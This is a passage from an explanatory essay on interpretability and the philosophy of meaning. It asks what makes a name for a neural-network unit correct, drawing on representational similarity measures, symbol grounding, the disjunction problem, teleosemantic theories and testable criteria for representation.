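Keeping the dictionary fixed avoids confusing changes in the model with differences between dictionaries, but a fixed dictionary has no entry for a category that is entirely new. The choice of measurement matters as well. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) subtracts an entry's average activation before training from its average afterwards. If an entry used to be active for ten passages about dogs and is now equally active for ten about cats, the difference is zero. (The study also examines which tokens activate an entry most, which would reveal the change.)

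Some information carries over well even when individual units change. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, for example to recognise whether a text is positive or negative. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports that probes for sentiment and truthfulness transferred between a model and its instruction-tuned version after the researchers fitted a map from one model's activations to the other's. The map was reliable only when they fitted it using examples from the task itself.

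A name found before further training is therefore a good first guess afterwards, but people need to test it again before relying on it. They can repeat the original precision, recall and influence tests on the new version. They should also add inputs like those used in the further training, because a change is most likely there.

### Sameness of meaning without matching units

Philosophers were already arguing about when two networks share a concept. In the 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, which has one dimension for each hidden unit. Two networks would then have similar concepts of a dog if they represented dogs at similar positions.

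Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that nobody can compare positions in two spaces without knowing which dimensions correspond. If two dimensions correspond because they stand for the same property, the theory assumes the sameness of meaning it was supposed to explain. If the dimensions are just the units, networks with different numbers of units share no space in which to compare positions.

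Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell offered a way round this in 2000. Instead of comparing positions, they measured the distance between every pair of inputs within each network, then calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances:

$$S=\mathrm{corr}\big(d_1(a,b),\,d_2(a,b)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs of inputs } a,b$$

For example, one network might place red and orange 1 unit of distance apart, orange and blue 3, and red and blue 4. If the corresponding distances in a second network are 2, 6 and 8, $S$ is 1, even if the second network has twice as many hidden units. Reordering or rotating the units doesn't change the distances. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, using different input codes and different numbers of hidden units, and found that the distances generally agreed closely. Churchland used their results to answer Fodor and Lepore, but did not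 persuade them.

The measure shows that two networks can arrange inputs alike without having matching units, as Li and colleagues also found for small groups of units. But the experimenter decides which inputs to the two networks count as the same, so part of the correspondence comes from outside the networks. A single overall score can also hide a missing concept. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show snails, only 2% of the pairs of photographs include a snail, so a network that represented snails badly could still score close to 1.

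A perfect score also doesn't show that a unit represents the same symbol in two networks. In the exclusive-or task, a network that swaps 0 and 1 keeps the digits exactly as far apart as a network that represents them correctly, so $S$ is 1. But the unit that represents "1" in one network is active for zeros in the other.

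## What would make a neuron's name correct?

If "1" is the wrong name for a unit that is active for zeros, some fact must make it wrong. That fact can't be the name itself, because the name has no effect on the network. Philosophers disagree about what the fact is.

### Names have no effect inside the network

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a unit named "A&B" switches on another unit, named "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears there, it writes P. Renaming the units doesn't change what the network does. Changing the expressions changes what the tape machine does, even if the new expression means the same as the old one. If someone writes "B&A" instead of "A&B", the machine writes B. (Fodor and Pylyshyn use the word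 "labels" for what are here called names.)

A name can also have parts that the unit lacks. The expression "A&B" on the tape contains "A", but the unit named "A&B" in the network is only connected to the unit named "A". The same is true of the formulas Mu and Andreas's program produced. The unit it named "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" has no separate part for buses, so deleting "autobus" from the name would not stop the unit from responding to them.

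Marcus grants that names can influence a network indirectly, through the programmers who choose the codes, and this influence can still matter a great deal. A network without hidden units cannot compute exclusive-or from two ordinary inputs, whatever its weights. A programmer could get round this by adding an input unit named "exactly one" and switching it on whenever the inputs differ. One connection to the output would then be enough, but Marcus considers this kind of solution unsatisfying because the programmer has already worked out the answer.

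Names also influence the people who read a program. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. In a summary of McDermott's paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine explains that such names describe what the programmer would like the code to do, not what it does. McDermott, who admitted to making the mistakes he described, suggested using a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone still thought the code understood something.

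Hidden units that designers name before training are especially prone to this mistake. The "conformation" units in Towell and Shavlik's DNA network kept their name although the trained network didn't use them. To apply McDermott's remedy, a researcher could rename a "pedestrian" unit "unit 17", show its activations and effects to someone who doesn't know the intended name, and see whether that person also calls it "pedestrian". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) finds the same habit in AI tests, which are often named after the skill researchers hope they measure.

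A name can be right or wrong even though it has no effect, just as a caption can name the wrong person without changing the photograph.

### Connecting names to things

Suppose you don't know any Chinese and have only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. You can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and so on, without ever learning what any of them means. Harnad used this example to explain the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a system could have meanings of their own, rather than only the meanings people give them. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher the dictionary, as cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would have nothing to start from.

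Harnad's solution starts with the senses. A system first forms a copy of the sensory pattern, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina, which allows it to judge how similar two things look. It then learns which features of the pattern reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them. The word "horse" becomes the name of whatever this feature detector picks out. If "stripes" has a detector too, the system can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and could recognise a zebra without having seen one. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the detectors from examples with feedback about their names. (His later experiments on categorical perception examined how such learning changes the distances between hidden activations.)

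Training on labelled photographs is very close to what he described. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (2025) describes an approach that trains a separate classifier for each word, and compares each classifier to a neuron that learns the concept for one word. An ordinary "dog" output unit has the same kind of connection to the world. Dogs affect photographs and the photographs affect the unit's activation, and this would still be true if everyone forgot the word "dog".

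But labelled training provides only the first half of Harnad's solution. A classifier with units for "horse" and "stripes" can't recognise zebras until someone adds a rule that combines the two. If the designer adds the rule but trains the network only on labels for "zebra", a reasoning shortcut may swap what the two units detect. Harnad thought a network's names could be grounded even if the network couldn't combine them.

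Language models are closer to the person with the dictionary, because much of their training consists of predicting text from other text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière considered whether a model's internal states could still refer to things. They argued that reference depends on a state having the right causal connection to a thing and a history that gives it the function of tracking that thing. A camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Text can provide the connection, since many of the people who wrote about dogs had seen some. Further training on human judgements of the model's answers can provide the function, if people reward answers for being true.

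Whether this works depends on what people reward. If they approve of a false statement about dogs because they believe it, training favours that statement. The model's internal states might then acquire the function of tracking what people believe about dogs. People's beliefs about common animals are usually right, but their beliefs about many other subjects may not be.

### Are single units too small to have names?

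In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that networks operate below the level of symbols. In a passage that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, he says that where a symbolic theory typically uses one symbol, a network typically uses many "sub-symbols". If so, a single unit may have no name in ordinary language.

Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, gives an example from Laakso and Cottrell's work on colour. One of their input codes used 12 measurements of the light that a colour sample reflected. Each measurement was a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, so the network had 96 input units. Two almost identical colours can differ in all eight units for one measurement, because 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000. The unit for the last digit is on exactly when the number is odd, but "odd" is not a property anyone would look for in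 colours. Shea finds it very hard to see what a single unit could represent, although each group of eight clearly represents a measurement.

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that Smolensky's sub-symbols still have meanings, only narrower ones. Linguists and psychologists had long analysed speech sounds and word meanings into smaller features without using networks. On this view, every unit that represents anything has a correct name, but it may be technical.

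Shea thinks it is also possible that single units carry information without representing anything. One thing carries information about another if its presence changes the other's probability. Suppose 2% of photographs show cats, but 60% of the photographs that activate a certain unit do. The unit's activation then carries information about cats. It also carries information about fur, sofas and anything else that is more common, or less common, in pictures of cats than in other pictures. Even a unit with random weights carries this kind of information. Shea says everyone agrees that representation requires something more, but people disagree about what.

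In NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English, he therefore attributes the categories "vowel" and "consonant" to patterns across the hidden layer. Single units help explain how training produced these patterns, but they need not have meanings of their own that combine into the meaning of a pattern. A program that has to name every unit would search for meanings that some units don't have.

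Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could carry out the operations of a symbol system, the way electronic circuits carry out the steps of a program. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) assumes that a symbolic theory correctly describes what a system computes, and tests whether networks could implement one such theory. If they can, the symbols might be real without corresponding to single units.

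### "Cat", "cat or car" or "V shape"?

Unit 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars in an image network, shows why carrying information isn't enough to give a unit a meaning. If the unit means "cat", it is wrong whenever a car activates it. If it means "cat or car", it is right both times. If it means "V shape", as Cammarata's account suggests, it is also right when the nose of a bullet train activates it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for "or". In the 1980s, Jerry Fodor used it to argue against theories like Fred Dretske's, which explained meaning in terms of information.

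In an invented example, the unit is active for 1,000 photographs in a collection, 600 of cats and 400 of cars. The collection includes 700 photographs of cats, 500 of cars and 1,250 with a V shape. All 1,000 photographs that activate the unit have a V shape. No photograph in the collection shows both a cat and a car.

| Proposed meaning | Photographs that fit | Fit and activate the unit | Intersection over union |
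|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 700 | 600 | 0.55 |
| Car | 500 | 400 | 0.36 |
| V shape | 1,250 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Cat or car | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.83 |
| Cat or car, except the 200 that don't activate the unit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

If a unit means whatever its activation matches best, the best match is always the last row, "whatever activates this unit", and the unit can never be wrong. If an output unit named "dog" were highest for a photograph of a wolf, that would not be a mistake, because the unit would mean "dog, or wolf that looks like this one". A theory of meaning has to explain how such a unit can be wrong.

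Fodor's own answer was that errors depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. Wolves activate the "dog" unit because they look like the dogs in the training photographs. If dogs didn't activate the unit, wolves wouldn't either, but dogs could still activate it if wolves stopped doing so. The unit therefore means "dog", and its response to the wolf is an error.

This works less well for unit 4e:55, because the answer depends on how one imagines breaking the connection. If someone changed the finished network so that V shapes no longer affected the unit, it might stop responding to both cats and cars, which favours "V shape". If someone instead removed every cat from the training photographs, the unit might never have formed, provided it started with cats and added cars later. That favours "cat". Shea notes that it isn't clear how to judge such imaginary cases, and that Fodor did not seem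 very attached to the theory.

### What training selected the unit for

Another approach is to ask why the unit has its present weights. Biologists say that a heart is for pumping blood, although it also makes a noise, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Shea applies similar reasoning to networks in his theory of infotel semantics. In this theory, a state may carry information about many things, but it represents the one that explains why training or evolution made the system behave as it does.

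For output units, the training targets mostly determine which name is correct. NETtalk's output units represent speech sounds because the researchers calculated its errors by comparing its outputs with speech sounds. Similarly, if a classifier has separate categories for dogs and wolves, the "dog" unit's target for a photograph of a wolf is 0. If the unit gives a probability of 0.7, it is wrong by 0.7, and we can say so without knowing what activates it most often.

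Training targets don't always settle whether a unit's name is correct. If annotators regularly label one kind of wolf "dog", the "dog" unit's target for those photographs is 1, and a unit that outputs 1 for them matches its targets but not the designer's definition of a dog. If the training set includes only cats, dogs and rabbits, "dog" and "dog or wolf" fit every target equally well, and only the designer's intention makes it an error for the unit to respond to a wolf. An output unit's name is therefore partly a decision about what the unit is for.

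A hidden unit has no target, but training may still have kept its connections because they were useful. NETtalk's hidden layer carried some information about letters before training. Afterwards it separated vowels from consonants, and the output units used the distinction to get the sounds right. Shea concludes that only the trained layer represents vowels. By the same reasoning, "the word 'papers'" accurately describes what activated the dictionary entry in an untrained language model, but the entry doesn't represent the word, because no training had given it that function.

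An experiment could apply this to unit 4e:55. Suppose that switching the unit off raises the network's average error on photographs of cats from 0.40 to 0.55. If it also raises the error on cars, from 0.30 to 0.38, the response to cars is useful, and "cat" is too narrow a name. If it lowers the error on cars to 0.25, the response is harmful, and "cat" looks better. This is indirect evidence, since it measures what the unit does now and not why training produced it. (Repeating the test at several stages of training would help.)

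The experiment can't show whether "cat or car" or "V shape" is the correct name, though. Shea discusses a similar difficulty with babies who, 30 minutes after birth, preferred to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. On Fodor's theory, whatever drives this preference seems at best to represent an arrangement of blobs, because the babies detect faces only by detecting blobs. On Shea's theory, it represents a face, because its function is to help babies learn about faces. Likewise, "V shape" may describe how unit 4e:55 detects things, and "cat or car" may describe what it is useful to detect, so two people could agree about every measurement of the unit and still prefer different names.

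### How the rest of the network uses it

The later layers receive only activations, not the photograph, so one might look for the unit's meaning in how its activation affects them. Naming a unit by its effect can give a different name from naming it by its input, as with the unit that could be called "New" for its input or "York" for its effect. If unit 4e:55 strongly affected the scores for cat breeds but not the scores for cars, that would favour the name "cat".

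Defining a unit's meaning by its use also creates a disjunction problem. Suppose a unit raises the scores for both cats and cars whenever it is active, even if the photograph shows only a cat. The later layers might be correctly using a sign of "cat or car", or misusing a sign of "cat". If the unit's meaning is whatever the later layers do with it, they can't misuse it. Shea's theory avoids this by combining use with training, so that only the uses that made the network succeed count toward the unit's meaning.

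People may use the same output unit for different purposes. A farmer might connect the "dog" unit to an alarm that protects sheep, and be glad that a wolf sets it off. A town that uses the same unit to count pet dogs would have to take the wolf out of its total. Treating a wolf as a dog has different consequences in the two cases, even though the unit's training targets are the same.

### Criteria that researchers can test

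In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned parts of these theories into criteria for language networks. A part of a network represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information in its task, and if the part can misrepresent the property. Researchers can check for information by training a probe to predict the property from the activations, and for use by removing the information and seeing whether the network does worse. They can check for misrepresentation by changing the activations so that the probe's prediction is wrong, then seeing whether the network behaves as if that prediction were true.

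The misrepresentation test is stricter than a test that switches the unit off. Suppose someone sets unit 4e:55 to a high value while the network processes a photograph of an empty sofa. If the cat scores rise and the car scores don't, the network is behaving as if there were a cat. If both rise equally, "cat" is a poor description of the mistake. If neither changes much, the result doesn't favour either name.

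A unit that represents whether a statement is true should meet further conditions. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024): accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Coherence requires a probe's probabilities to be consistent, so if it gives "Paris is in France" 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. If it gives both statements 0.9, it may be detecting that they mention a familiar city, even if its answers to simple questions are usually right.

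Several experiments from 2026 partly meet these standards. Tigges and colleagues studied information and use together by tracing a unit's connections in both directions. Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing for misrepresentation when they swapped the J-lens vectors of two items, which usually shifted the model's answers towards the new item. These experiments can show that a name describes a state's causes and effects, but not which of a unit's ordinary activations are errors, because that requires a standard for what the unit ought to do.

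### When every measurement is in

Suppose researchers knew everything that activates unit 4e:55, how training produced its weights and what every later unit does with its activation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* gives a reason to be suspicious of the further question of whether the unit *really* means "cat".

His example is a factory that sorts blue eggs, called "bleggs", from red cubes, called "rubes". Bleggs are furry, glow in the dark and usually contain the metal vanadium, while rubes are smooth, don't glow and contain palladium. About 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium instead. These eggs belong in the bin with the rubes, but they still glow like bleggs. Whether to call them bleggs therefore depends on what one wants to predict or do.

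Yudkowsky compares two networks that could predict an object's unknown properties from its known ones. In the first, five units stand for colour, shape, texture, glow and metal, and every unit connects to every other. That takes 10 connections, and 100 properties would take 4,950. In the second, each of the five units connects only to a central unit for "blegg or rube", which takes 5 connections, or 100 for 100 properties. But the activation of this extra unit can still vary after someone has observed all five properties and fixed the values of their units.

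He thinks human brains are more like the second network. That would explain why people who know an object's colour, shape, texture, glow and metal content may still wonder whether it is really a blegg, or why people who know Pluto's size and orbit argue about whether it is a planet. Their feeling that there is more to discover comes from how they categorise things, and observing the object further would not answer the question.

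One reply is that a central unit can stand for something real. If one geological process produced the bleggs and another produced the rubes, "is it really a blegg?" could mean "which process made it?", which is a reasonable question even after someone has observed all five properties. But the object's origin is then a sixth fact to find out, and once people know it, they can still ask whether the object is really a blegg.

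The same reasoning applies to names for units. Someone who asks whether a unit means "cat" may be asking what activates it, what training selected it for, or what will happen if someone switches it off. Researchers can look for an answer to each of these questions. On a deflationary view, there is nothing more to find after that, and a name is only a useful summary of the answers. The philosopher Frances Egan has defended a related view of cognitive science in general, in which statements about what an internal state represents are a "gloss" that helps people understand a theory, while the theory itself describes the computation.

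A summary can still be badly wrong. "Cat", "cat or car" and "V shape" compete as names for unit 4e:55 because they lead to different predictions. If two names led to the same predictions about the unit's activations and effects, a deflationist would say that no further fact could make one name right and the other wrong.

This is harder to accept in the wolf's case. Every measurement of the "dog" unit could fit the summary "dogs and some wolves", yet a person who installed the classifier to recognise dogs would still count the wolf as a mistake. A deflationist can agree, because the standard comes from the person's purpose and not from a hidden fact about the unit. But people rarely write down a purpose for a hidden unit, so someone who wants to treat a "deception" unit's response to a joke as a false alarm must first decide what counts as deception.
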